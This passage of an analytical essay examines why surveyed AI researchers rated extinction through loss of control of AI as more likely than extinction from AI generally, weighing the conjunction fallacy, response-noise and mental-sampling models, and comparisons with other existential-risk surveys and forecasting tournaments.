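| Feminist bank tellers | 32.3 | – | – |

When unrelated categories were present, every combination in the table got significantly higher average estimates than "bank tellers", as Kahneman had predicted for "and are". Without them, only the combination using the ambiguous "and" did, as Hertwig had predicted. Neither had expected the unrelated categories to matter so much. A second story, about a man called James, produced no effect in the first experiment.

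Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect and mattered less when people also judged other categories. Kahneman called the result without those categories a complete surprise, and conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people don't rely on representativeness. They agreed that unrelated categories lead people to compare, but disagreed about what happens next. Kahneman suspected that people who judge a single description think more carefully about its wording. Hertwig pointed out that the five unrelated categories had lowered the estimates for "bank tellers" but barely changed those for "and are". An experimenter might therefore create or remove the effect by choosing what else people judge.

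Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated these experiments in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, they found the effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for the idea that ambiguity causes it.

### Which objections apply to the survey?

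The objection about "and" doesn't apply, because the control question joins the cause to the outcome with "causing". "Feminist bank tellers" also has no "and", and people still gave it higher numbers than "bank tellers". Respondents also couldn't have read the general question as "a catastrophe without loss of control" by contrasting it with the control question, since nobody saw both.

The objection about "probability" is weaker here than in the Linda problem. AI Impacts asked for a percentage, most machine learning researchers use probabilities in their work, and the question has no character sketch that becomes irrelevant if "probability" is read mathematically. But asking for a number doesn't guarantee a mathematical answer, since 67% of students broke the rule when giving numerical estimates. Some respondents may have used the percentage to rate how plausible the scenario sounded. That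 would not fully explain the reversal, because the scenario in the control question would still have to sound more plausible than the one in the broader question.

Reversals also occur when neither word is present. Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with seven-letter words and again found a reversal between separate groups, with average estimates of 425 for words ending in "ing" and 212 for words with "n" as the sixth letter. When the same people estimated both, the averages were in the right order, with 282 for "ing" words and 457 for words with "n" sixth, and only 26% gave "ing" words the higher estimate. So asking separate groups can produce a reversal even when the wording is hard to misread.

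Hertwig and Gigerenzer's general point about relevance does apply. People assume that a questioner has a reason for each phrase, so a respondent who reads "human inability to control" may conclude that they should imagine that situation and judge what would follow, which is the conditional reading.

Of the three experiments, the one without unrelated categories is also the closest to the survey, in which people gave a number for one extinction question without ranking it against other events. The effect disappeared in that experiment when the wording was clear, which makes it somewhat less likely that representativeness alone produced the survey's result. But the students in the experiment counted people instead of judging the probability of a single event, and Hertwig considered it an open question whether the effect would also disappear for probabilities. The detail added in the experiment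 was also a description, while the survey's narrower question added a cause.

### If the readings differ

It may be impossible to draw a sharp line between reading the question differently and making an error in judgment. Someone who takes the failure of control as given is answering a different question, while someone who anchors on the same 20% and stops at 10% has understood the question but not adjusted enough. If a survey records only one number from each person, we can't tell whether a few people did the first or many did the second. Tversky and Kahneman asked for the conditional probability separately in the heart attack problem, but AI Impacts did not.

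If different readings caused the reversal, the respondents were consistent, but we can't treat the risk in the narrower question as a subset of the risk in the broader one. AI Impacts' argument for a minimum overall risk would also fail for the control answers if respondents estimated the chance of catastrophe given that control fails. A 10% chance of catastrophe given failure and a 30% chance of failure imply only a 3% chance of catastrophe by that route. On the wider-outcome or direct-cause reading, the general question's 5% median would instead leave out part of the risk that respondents believed in.

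## Can random error in judgment raise the narrower answer?

Respondents could also have read both questions as AI Impacts intended and believed that loss of control is only part of the risk, yet still given higher answers to the control question. Their answers may have included *response noise*, which is random variation in the number a person gives for the same belief. For example, a researcher whose considered view is 8% might write 5% one day and 10% the next.

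Response noise is easy to confuse with sampling error and *shared bias*. Sampling error arises because chance decides who is in each group, and it is unlikely to explain the 2023 gap in the means. Shared bias is a tendency for most people to err in the same direction, for example because a question names a vivid cause. A larger survey reduces sampling error but not shared bias. Even in a large survey, response noise may not average out near 0%, although some people will write too high a number and others too low.

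### Why errors near zero can be lopsided

Someone whose considered view is 2% can answer at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high. Even so, their answers will be too high on average only if the upward errors add up to more than the downward ones. Suppose they imagine ten possible futures and report the share that end in catastrophe. They will usually count none and answer 0%, and occasionally count one and answer 10%, but over many occasions their answers will still average 2%.

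Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, describe a process in which they do. In their model, *probability theory plus noise*, a person estimates how likely an event is by recalling cases and counting those in which it happened. The person has a small chance, d, of misreading each case, so that they count a case without the event as one with it, or the reverse. If P is the probability they would report without any misreading, then

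average estimate = (1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

Suppose a researcher imagines 100 futures, 5 of which end in catastrophe, and has a 10% chance of misreading each one. On average, they will correctly count 4.5 of the 5 catastrophes and wrongly count 9.5 of the 95 other futures, for an estimate of 14%. The estimate is too high because there are far more other futures to misread than catastrophes. On average, the two kinds of mistake would cancel if half the futures ended in catastrophe, and the estimate would be too low if more than half did. So random error can give respondents a shared bias toward the middle of the scale.

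The model doesn't require real memories, so it could apply to extinction even though nobody can recall one. Costello and Watts suggest that people also imagine cases, and they report that the model fits estimates for future events too, such as a rise in cigarette taxes.

### When noise can reverse the averages

If the chance of misreading is the same for both questions, noise cannot give the control question the higher average. The difference between the two averages is

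(1 − 2d) × (P(E) − P(C))

where E is the event in the general question and C the event in the control question. This can't be negative as long as people misread fewer than half of the cases. For the person whose consistent answers are 8% and 6%, a 10% chance of misreading gives averages of 16.4% and 14.8%. The gap is smaller but still in the right order. The medians can't reverse either, because turning a harmless future into a catastrophe always makes a high count more likely.

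Equal noise can still make individuals contradict themselves. If someone's two probabilities are close together, random error will put the narrower one higher on almost half of all occasions, but never on more than half. This was a problem for the original model, since more than 85% of people make the error about Linda. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, therefore allowed for extra noise when an event has several parts, because classifying a case as "A and B" takes two decisions and each can go wrong. A small increase is enough to reverse the averages:

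| Question | Probability without noise | Chance of misreading | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Control | 4% | 13% | about 16% |

If Δd is the extra chance of misreading, a reversal requires

Δd × (1 − 2P(C)) > (1 − 2d) × (P(E) − P(C))

In the table, the left side is 0.0276 and the right side is 0.008. For random error to raise the narrower answer above the broader one, the narrower event has to be less likely than not, and its probability has to be close to that of the broader event. Both conditions plausibly hold for the extinction questions, at least among researchers who think loss of control is the main danger.

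The assumption of extra noise is the weakest. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) objects that there is no prior reason to expect different amounts of noise for single events and for combinations, and that noise matters mainly for very likely or very unlikely events. The second objection doesn't count against the explanation here, because most respondents thought extinction very unlikely. The first is more serious. "Rain and wind" takes more checking than "rain", but the general question already has two parts, since a future counts only if there is a catastrophe and AI caused it. The control question makes the cause more specific, which may or may not make the question harder to judge. Costello and Watts concede that the line between single events and combinations isn't sharp.

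With a 10% chance of misreading, the general question's 2023 mean of 16.2% corresponds to an average belief of just under 8%. If respondents attributed three quarters of that to loss of control, they would have to misread about 15% of cases on the control question to reach its 2023 mean of 19.4%, which is 5 points more noise than on the general question. When Costello and Watts fitted their model to two older sets of data, the best-fitting values for this extra noise were 4 points and 1.5 points.

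Random error explains the medians less well than the means. At a 10% rate of misreading, even someone who thinks catastrophe impossible would answer 10% on average, yet at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less to the general question. If random error raised the means, it probably affected a minority of people a great deal and most people very little.

### Estimates from a few mental samples

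Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, arrive at nearly the same predictions without assuming that people misread anything. They start from the problem that a few cases are a poor guide to a probability. Someone who remembers a single throw at a fairground coconut, which hit, shouldn't conclude that they will hit it every time. In their model, people allow for this by combining the cases that come to mind with a general expectation about probabilities. If the event occurs in S of N mental samples, the estimate is

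(S + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

The number β sets the strength of the expectation, and works like adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. With β = 1, the single successful throw gives an estimate of 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, instead of 100%. Over many occasions, the average estimate is

(N ÷ (N + 2β)) × P + β ÷ (N + 2β)

This equals Costello and Watts's average when d = β ÷ (N + 2β). The estimate moves closer to 50% when there are fewer samples.

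Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples when judging a combination of statements, because checking two statements takes longer than checking one. Suppose β is 1 and a respondent imagines eight futures for the general question but only six for the control question. If the underlying probabilities are 5% and 4%, the average answers will be 14% and 15.5%, again in the wrong order. But the result depends heavily on β. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and got 0.27. With that value, both averages are about 7.8% and the reversal disappears.

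Very low answers are also hard to explain with the sampler, because someone who imagines no catastrophes still answers β ÷ (N + 2β). With β = 1, an answer of 1% requires 98 samples. The published spread of the general answers suggests that about a quarter of respondents answered around 1% or less. These people must have considered many futures, started with a different expectation, or used some other method, such as reasoning that extinction is very hard to bring about.

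The two models differ in what they imply about rationality. Costello and Watts treat the pull toward the middle as a side effect of faulty counting. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a sensible correction that makes each estimate more accurate on average but makes a person's estimates less consistent with one another.

### Sums in which the errors cancel

Costello and Watts tested their model with combinations of estimates in which the noise should disappear. Probability theory requires that

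P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Equal noise adds d to each of the four estimates, but these additions cancel in the sum because two estimates are added and two are subtracted. In the first experiment, 83 people estimated how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland, such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, yet the sum averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

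A second experiment, with 66 students, added sums in which one or two of the errors should not cancel. For example, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) equals zero under probability theory, but it adds two probabilities and subtracts only one, so noise should make it equal d.

| Errors left over | Sums tested | Prediction | Average results, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | −3.9 and 3.8 |
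| One | 4 | d | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| Two | 2 | 2d | 48.7 and 52.7 |

The sums with two leftover errors were about twice as large as those with one, as the model predicts. The top row is less impressive than the paper makes it look. The paper emphasizes that the row's two sums averaged −0.01, but they did so only because one was almost 4 points too low and the other almost 4 points too high. Each would be more than three standard errors from zero if the 594 values behind it were independent, but they aren't quite, because each student contributed nine.

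Costello and Watts argued that people who rely on rules of thumb would have no reason to produce sums near zero. They later acknowledged that a rival model, in which people estimate the probability of "A and B" as a weighted average of the probabilities of A and B, also predicts zero for the first sum, but they argued that only their model explains how the sum varies from one pair of events to another.

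They also found that students with a higher estimated d committed the conjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57). This is weaker support than it seems, because several of the sums used to estimate d add the student's answer for "A and B". Anyone who overestimates combinations, for whatever reason, will therefore get a higher d and also commit the fallacy more often.

The leftover sums imply that students misread about 25% of cases. AI researchers can't have misread that many when they answered the extinction questions. With a 25% error rate, nobody's average answer could be below 25%, but the mean answers were all between 14% and 21%.

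In an experiment by Håkan Nilsson and colleagues, people judged everything twice, and averaging each person's two answers produced more fallacies. This is another challenge to the random-error explanation, because averaging should remove some of the error and make fallacies rarer. Costello and Watts attribute the result to rounding. When people answer in multiples of ten, they often give both events the same number, which doesn't count as a fallacy, and averaging breaks many of these ties. In their simulation with rounded answers, fallacies rose from 16% of single answers to 19% of averages.

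Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments to compare the models. Students estimated the probabilities of single events, combinations and *conditional* events, such as frost if the day is icy. The conditional estimates best distinguish the models, which predict the same average answers to everything else. In the first experiment, 59 students judged closely related kinds of weather, and the sampler fit the average answers better for 40 of them, compared with 18 for the noise model. In the second, 84 students judged less closely related kinds, and the sampler did better for 52. But when the researchers compared the full range of each student's answers, the noise model did as well or better once they allowed for large numbers of mental samples. The choice of model hardly matters for the extinction questions, since both need something extra to make the control answers higher.

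### Does the fallacy need a story?

Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, dispute that noise explains the conjunction fallacy. Tentori helped develop the confirmation account, on which people overrate a combination when the evidence supports the added detail. Crupi and Tentori point out that judgments distorted by noise would still be systematically biased, so the noise model doesn't show that people's answers are rational. Costello and Watts agree, and say that only the process behind the answers is rational.

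The larger disagreement is over evidence that people can judge a bank teller like Linda more likely to own an umbrella than to be a feminist, but still judge "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller who owns an umbrella". A model that only moves every estimate toward 50% can't produce this reversal, because it keeps the two combinations in their original order. Zhu and colleagues accept that the basic form of their sampler fails here, but say the noise model can match the result with the right settings. They add that other data count against the confirmation explanation, since the fallacy was less common where confirmation was stronger.

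Costello and Watts in turn criticize representativeness, using experiments that Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen published in 1991. People committed the fallacy just as often when they judged the eyes and hair color of aliens on imaginary planets, which they had no ready-made picture of. They also committed it when the two statements were about different people, such as "Linda is an active feminist" and "Bill plays jazz", a combination that no single person can resemble. So a matching story isn't necessary for the fallacy, although it might still make it more common.

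Noise can also explain part of the effect of naming a cause. In Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack problem, the error was half as common when being over 55 and having had a heart attack described two different men. When both describe the same man, the link between age and heart attacks makes the combination more probable. This brings its probability closer to that of a heart attack alone, so random error reverses the order more often. The same would be true of loss of control if researchers think most AI catastrophes would happen that way.

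Some sampling models resemble the explanations based on unpacking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that naming a typical example gives people a good starting point for finding cases, while naming an atypical one leads them to cases that are hard to find. "Human inability to control" might be a better starting point than "future AI advances". *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the model in which each mental sample depends on the one before. If the control question made catastrophes easier to imagine in this way, its answers would be higher because of which futures people sampled, even if they were no noisier.

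### When "50" means "no idea"

When surveys ask for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many people answer 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, concluded from two studies that some of them use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, so their answers aren't estimates. The excess of 50s disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit options instead of supplying their own number. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, warns that taking such answers at face value distorts any statistic calculated from the whole group.

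On the extinction questions, each additional 1% of respondents who write 50 instead of 5 raises the mean by 0.45 points. To produce the 2023 gap of 3.2 points, about 47 more of the 661 respondents (7%) would have to do this on the control question than on the general one. It isn't obvious why they would. The control question may be harder for someone who has never thought about controlling AI, but "future AI advances" is vaguer, which could also leave people with no idea what to answer. AI Impacts' anonymized data would show whether 50 was more common on one question than on the other.

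### Do the survey answers look noisy?

The control answers had both a higher mean and a wider spread in each year. More random error could produce this pattern, but so could a real increase in the higher answers. If every general answer in 2023 had been about 20% larger, enough to match the control mean, the standard deviation would have risen from 23 to about 27.5, above the control question's 26.

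Costello and Watts's model doesn't even guarantee a wider spread. If two researchers hold beliefs of 2% and 60%, their average answers are 46.4 points apart with a 10% chance of misreading, but only 42.9 points apart with a 13% chance. Noise brings the average answers of people with different beliefs closer together while adding scatter to each person's answers, so the spread grows only if the second effect is larger. In their weather data, the average standard deviation was 0.22 for combinations against 0.16 for single events when people estimated a number of days out of 100. When people estimated probabilities, as in the survey, it was 0.23 against 0.21 or 0.22.

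A pull toward 50% should also raise the lowest answers most, but the published spreads from 2023 suggest that answers to the two questions differed most at the high end. The 100-year question also counts against the idea that extra detail adds noise. It adds a time limit to the general question, yet its answers had a lower mean and a slightly smaller spread. Noise could still be part of the explanation if respondents find a time limit easier to take into account than a cause.

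A standard deviation across people mixes response noise with disagreement, so researchers must ask the same person more than once to measure the noise. Zhu and colleagues asked each of their questions three times. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes using the variation between repeated judgments to work out how many mental samples a person draws. AI Impacts asked each respondent about extinction only once per survey.

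### What should happen with likely events?

Random noise and a vivid story should have different effects on estimates above 50%. Extra noise raises estimates below 50% but lowers those above it. Suppose a very worried researcher puts the overall risk at 80% and the risk through loss of control at 75%. With a 10% chance of misreading on both questions, the average answers are 74% and 70%. Raising the chance to 13% on the control question lowers its average to 68.5%. If naming loss of control makes a catastrophe seem more likely, it should raise this researcher's answer as well.

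Older data on likely events partly contradict the noise model. Costello and Watts used data from a 1996 experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon, in which people judged ten combinations of two likely statements. As the model predicts, fewer than half of the people committed the fallacy for nine of the ten. But for six of the ten, the average estimate for the combination was higher than the average for its less likely statement, by 4 to 9 points in four cases and by 1 point in the other two. All these averages were above 50%, where extra noise should have lowered the estimate for the combination.

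In a second set of data, people looked at colored shapes and then estimated the chance of picking, say, a red square. When the true chance of such a combination was 80%, the average estimates in two experiments were 80% and 78%, while the noise model predicted 75%. When the true chance was 40%, the average estimates were 50% and 51%, while the model predicted 42%. Noise may explain part of that error, but it can't move an average from 40% to above 50%.

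AI Impacts' data allow a similar check based on answers to the five-outcome question. An analyst could compare the control and general answers separately for people who gave "extremely bad" a low probability and for those who gave it more than 50%. If extra noise caused the reversal, the reversal should disappear in the second group. That group must be small, because the mean was 9%, so fewer than one respondent in five can have answered above 50%. A new survey could avoid this problem by asking about something most researchers expect, such as AI making it easier to spread false information, and naming a cause for only half of the respondents.

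## Do other surveys show the same reversal?

Some other surveys also report a higher probability for a narrower event than for a broader one. In most of these cases, different people answered the two questions. When the same people answered both, they usually gave the broader event a probability at least as high as the narrower one. But the surveys differ in so many other ways that having the same people answer both questions may not be the reason.

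### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

The closest parallel comes from two surveys in 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who study the long-term risks of AI. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety. The second asked how likely this was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Forty-four people replied. The medians were 20% for too little research and 30% for unintended behavior, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

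Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked a similar group about existential catastrophe from AI in general. They counted extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential, including cases in which people survive but use AI badly. Their 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Bensinger's question about unintended behavior leaves out deliberate misuse, yet its median was three times as high.

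Nobody assigned researchers to the two surveys at random, so the difference doesn't imply that anyone would break the subset rule. Both surveys went to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger's also went to OpenAI and DeepMind, while the other went to about eight more organizations and to independent researchers. MIRI's staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. Those five gave unintended behavior a mean of 80%. Without them, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%, still well above the other survey's 23%. But the 22 people who named a different employer had a mean of 28%. In a group that small, chance could easily explain the 5-point gap between the means, although the group's median was still 26%.

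Bensinger and a member of the other team discussed further explanations online. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been may sound more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even if the two phrases are supposed to mean much the same thing. Some people may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. One of Bensinger's respondents, who answered 20% to both questions, was unsure whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better. That respondent would have given a lower number for the destruction of the world. AI Impacts' two extinction questions don't have this problem because they use the same outcome.

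The answer formats also differed. Bensinger's respondents could give any number. The other team's respondents chose from a list of 33 percentages that started at 0.0001%, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought such a list might make low answers seem normal. He also suspected that some of his own respondents knew he considered the risk high and had adjusted their answers toward his. The higher median for the narrower question is therefore weak evidence that naming a cause raises people's answers.

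Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked their respondents about an existential catastrophe within the next 50 years. The median was 5% and the mean 12%, about half the figures without a time limit, so the narrower event correctly got the lower estimates. Bensinger's respondents also saw both of his questions. Neither event includes the other, but some people explained in their comments how the two were related. Someone who answered 20% and 90% wrote that technical research was only one of many things needed to prevent the outcome. Another person put too little research slightly higher, at 73% against 70%, because it could also leave unsolved dangers that are unrelated to AI disobeying its users.

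### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts' own survey contains a much larger reversal, between "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task) and "full automation of labor" (machines that can do every occupation). Since occupations consist of tasks, the first all but implies the second. It should therefore be no more probable by any given date, and its 50% date should be no earlier. Grace and colleagues report the opposite in three waves:

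| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

To get these dates, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The reversal doesn't depend on that method, because it also appears in the median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates:

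| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 about tasks and 774 about occupations. We can use the same method as for the extinction questions to estimate the minimum number who would break the subset rule. About 85% of the answers about tasks gave machines at least a 4% chance of doing every task within 20 years. At most half of the answers about occupations can have been that high, because their median was 2%. If these shares held in the whole population, at least 35 people in 100 would break the rule, compared with a minimum of about 4 in 100 for the extinction questions.

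However, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This should raise their answers, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. For the next 20 years, the mean probability was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. For the instruction alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to think that science had at most a 35% chance of avoiding a major disruption (12.3 ÷ 34.7), which would be very pessimistic.

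The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when machines could do every occupation, people estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought of a job that machines won't be able to do for a century is unlikely to say that they will be able to do every job in 30 years. People asked about tasks did not have to name the hardest task. If this explains the gap, the broader event got a lower probability because people had an obstacle in mind. That could explain the extinction answers only if the phrase "future AI advances" makes people think of reasons why extinction won't happen.

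The dates also depended on whether respondents gave years for fixed probabilities or probabilities for fixed years, although both groups were describing the same event. The median respondent who gave years expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence after 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at only 30%. For retail salespeople, the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance by 2043 at 50%, while about 85% of those who gave years expected a 50% chance by then or earlier. This pattern has appeared since 2016. It can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, which exists in both formats, but it shows that answers can shift a great deal even when neither question is narrower.

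### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people estimated the probabilities of both broader and narrower events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 were experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI or nuclear war. Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, with prizes for good explanations.

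According to Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain. Extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, because the population would have to shrink by an average of about 60% every five years to fall from 8 billion to 5,000 by then, and far more than 10% of people would have to die in at least one five-year period.

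The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* does not show the reversal. The experts' median probability by 2100 was 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. For AI alone, the AI experts' medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters' were 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups also gave later deadlines higher probabilities than earlier ones.

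Participants estimated the total risk separately from the risk of each cause, so we can check whether the parts add up. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
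| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

No single cause had a higher median probability than the total, and the sum of the medians wasn't higher either. If naming causes had inflated the answers, the sum could have exceeded the total, as it did for causes of death in Tversky and Koehler's experiment. But sums of medians can be misleading. Suppose three people each see a 10% chance of extinction, one from AI, one from nuclear war and one from a pandemic, and no chance from anything else. The median for each cause is then 0%, so the medians sum to 0%, but the median total is 10%. The superforecasters may also have included causes in their totals that are missing from the table. The pathogen estimates came from a separate survey after the tournament, and not everyone answered it.

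For another question in that later survey, people had to assume that human-level AI, meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labor or transform the world as profoundly, would arise by 2070. On that assumption, the 78 superforecasters who responded gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, compared with their earlier 0.225% for extinction through AI without the assumption. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 1% covers extinction from any cause. An assumption can therefore go with a much higher answer, as we would expect if some respondents took loss of control for granted in AI Impacts' control question.

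Individual forecasts can be inconsistent even when the medians are consistent. One participant later recalled that other forecasters had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. The tournament also gave people far more time than a 15-minute questionnaire, and some of them changed their minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the podcast interview *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the AI experts' median for extinction through AI fell from 6% to 3% between their first private forecasts and the end of the tournament. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

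Consistency also doesn't show which group is right, because both groups' medians obeyed the subset rule even though they differed by a factor of eight on extinction through AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. Short-range results haven't settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

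In an older survey, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks how likely various dangers were to kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction by 2100. For superintelligent AI, Hadshar gives 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, which just satisfies the subset rule. Taken literally, equal probabilities would mean that an AI that killed at least a billion people would certainly kill everyone. But respondents can give different answers to the two questions even when the medians are equal, as they did in AI Impacts' survey.

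### Percentages and "1 in X"

Where response format had its largest effect, the probabilities changed enormously, but the broader question still got the higher median. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Williams says they were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both medians were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

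The researchers then showed people eight or ten rare events with known probabilities and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI. The AI median was still lower, as the subset rule requires. So two answers can be consistent with each other even when both depend almost entirely on how the researchers asked.

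The researchers changed the examples and the format at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from each. The examples seem to have mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the least likely ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. These people may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, in which case neither "5%" nor "1 in 15 million" was a real estimate.

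Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, but that it may be smaller because the researchers know about AI and have quantitative training. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with low probabilities, gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If unfamiliarity with low probabilities had inflated the answers, we might expect the opposite. This is only suggestive, though, because people who already consider a risk serious are more likely to think about it.

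An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, added that most of the tournament's experts already held considered views, which left less room for the format to influence them. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a hundred times weaker among experts and still lower their estimates by a factor of thousands. By September 2024 the institute hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, so there was no direct evidence either way.

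Members of the public were less consistent when the connection between two questions was harder to see. Their median date for human extinction was the year 2500, but their median estimate of how many people were still to be born was 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take about 70 years. Even with very low fertility, at least 10 billion more people would be born before 2200, according to a projection Williams cites. People had answered both questions, but many probably didn't check one answer against the other.

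### The general question at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reused AI Impacts' general question with a different response format. They surveyed people at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 attendees whose answers they matched, the median before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. After the talk, it was in the 60–80% range.

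Most of this difference probably comes from who attended. Kestin and Soares also point to considerable advances in AI between the surveys and to two changes in the question. They asked people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one way of avoiding a catastrophe. They also offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number. The lowest two, "under 5%" and "5–20%", would have covered most of the AI researchers' answers. The midpoints of all seven average 50%, so people choosing at random would have had almost the same mean as the attendees' 50.5% before the talk. The attendees surely weren't all guessing, but partition dependence could have pulled some of the lower answers upward.

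Kestin and Soares didn't ask the control question, so their study can't be used to test for a reversal. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the mean answer had risen by about 6 points, roughly twice the gap between AI Impacts' two extinction questions in 2023. Among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 gave a higher answer and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who described themselves as experts, 2 gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. The wording of a question may also have more influence on people without settled views, but this group was too small and self-selected to establish that.

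### Is the design responsible?

The comparisons differ both in who answered and in what makes one event narrower:

| Narrower event | Broader event | What narrows it | Same people? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through loss of control of AI | Catastrophe from AI | Cause | No | Reversed |
| Loss of future value because AI misbehaves (Bensinger) | Existential catastrophe from AI (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett) | Mainly cause | No | Reversed |
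| Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Ability | No | Reversed |
| AI catastrophe within 100 years | AI catastrophe at any time | Date | No | Right |
| AI catastrophe within 50 years | AI catastrophe at any time | Date | Yes | Right |
| Extinction (tournament) | Death of more than 10% of humans | Severity | Yes | Right |
| Extinction through AI (tournament and public) | Extinction from any cause | Cause | Yes | Right |
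| Extinction or disempowerment (general question) | "Extremely bad" outcome (five-outcome question) | Mainly severity | Yes | Means reversed |

A time limit led to the right order whether or not the same people answered both questions. The tournament's answers about catastrophe and extinction might also have been in the right order if separate groups had answered, since "more than 10% of humans" and "fewer than 5,000 people" make it obvious which outcome is worse. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether seeing both questions prevents a reversal.

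Extinction through AI and extinction from any cause make a better comparison, because the narrower question names a cause. But "any cause" also includes nuclear war, pandemics and much else. Both the superforecasters and the public could have more than doubled their median for AI without exceeding their median for all causes. In AI Impacts' survey, a smaller error could reverse the order. If researchers think loss of control accounts for three quarters of the risk from AI, overestimating that part by just over a third is enough to put the narrower answer above the broader one. The same people could therefore put the tournament's two answers in the right order and AI Impacts' two in the wrong order.

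The last row of the table suggests that respondents can give inconsistent answers even when they answer both questions, although differences between those two questions could make some of the answers consistent. Respondents may also have treated the questions as unrelated.

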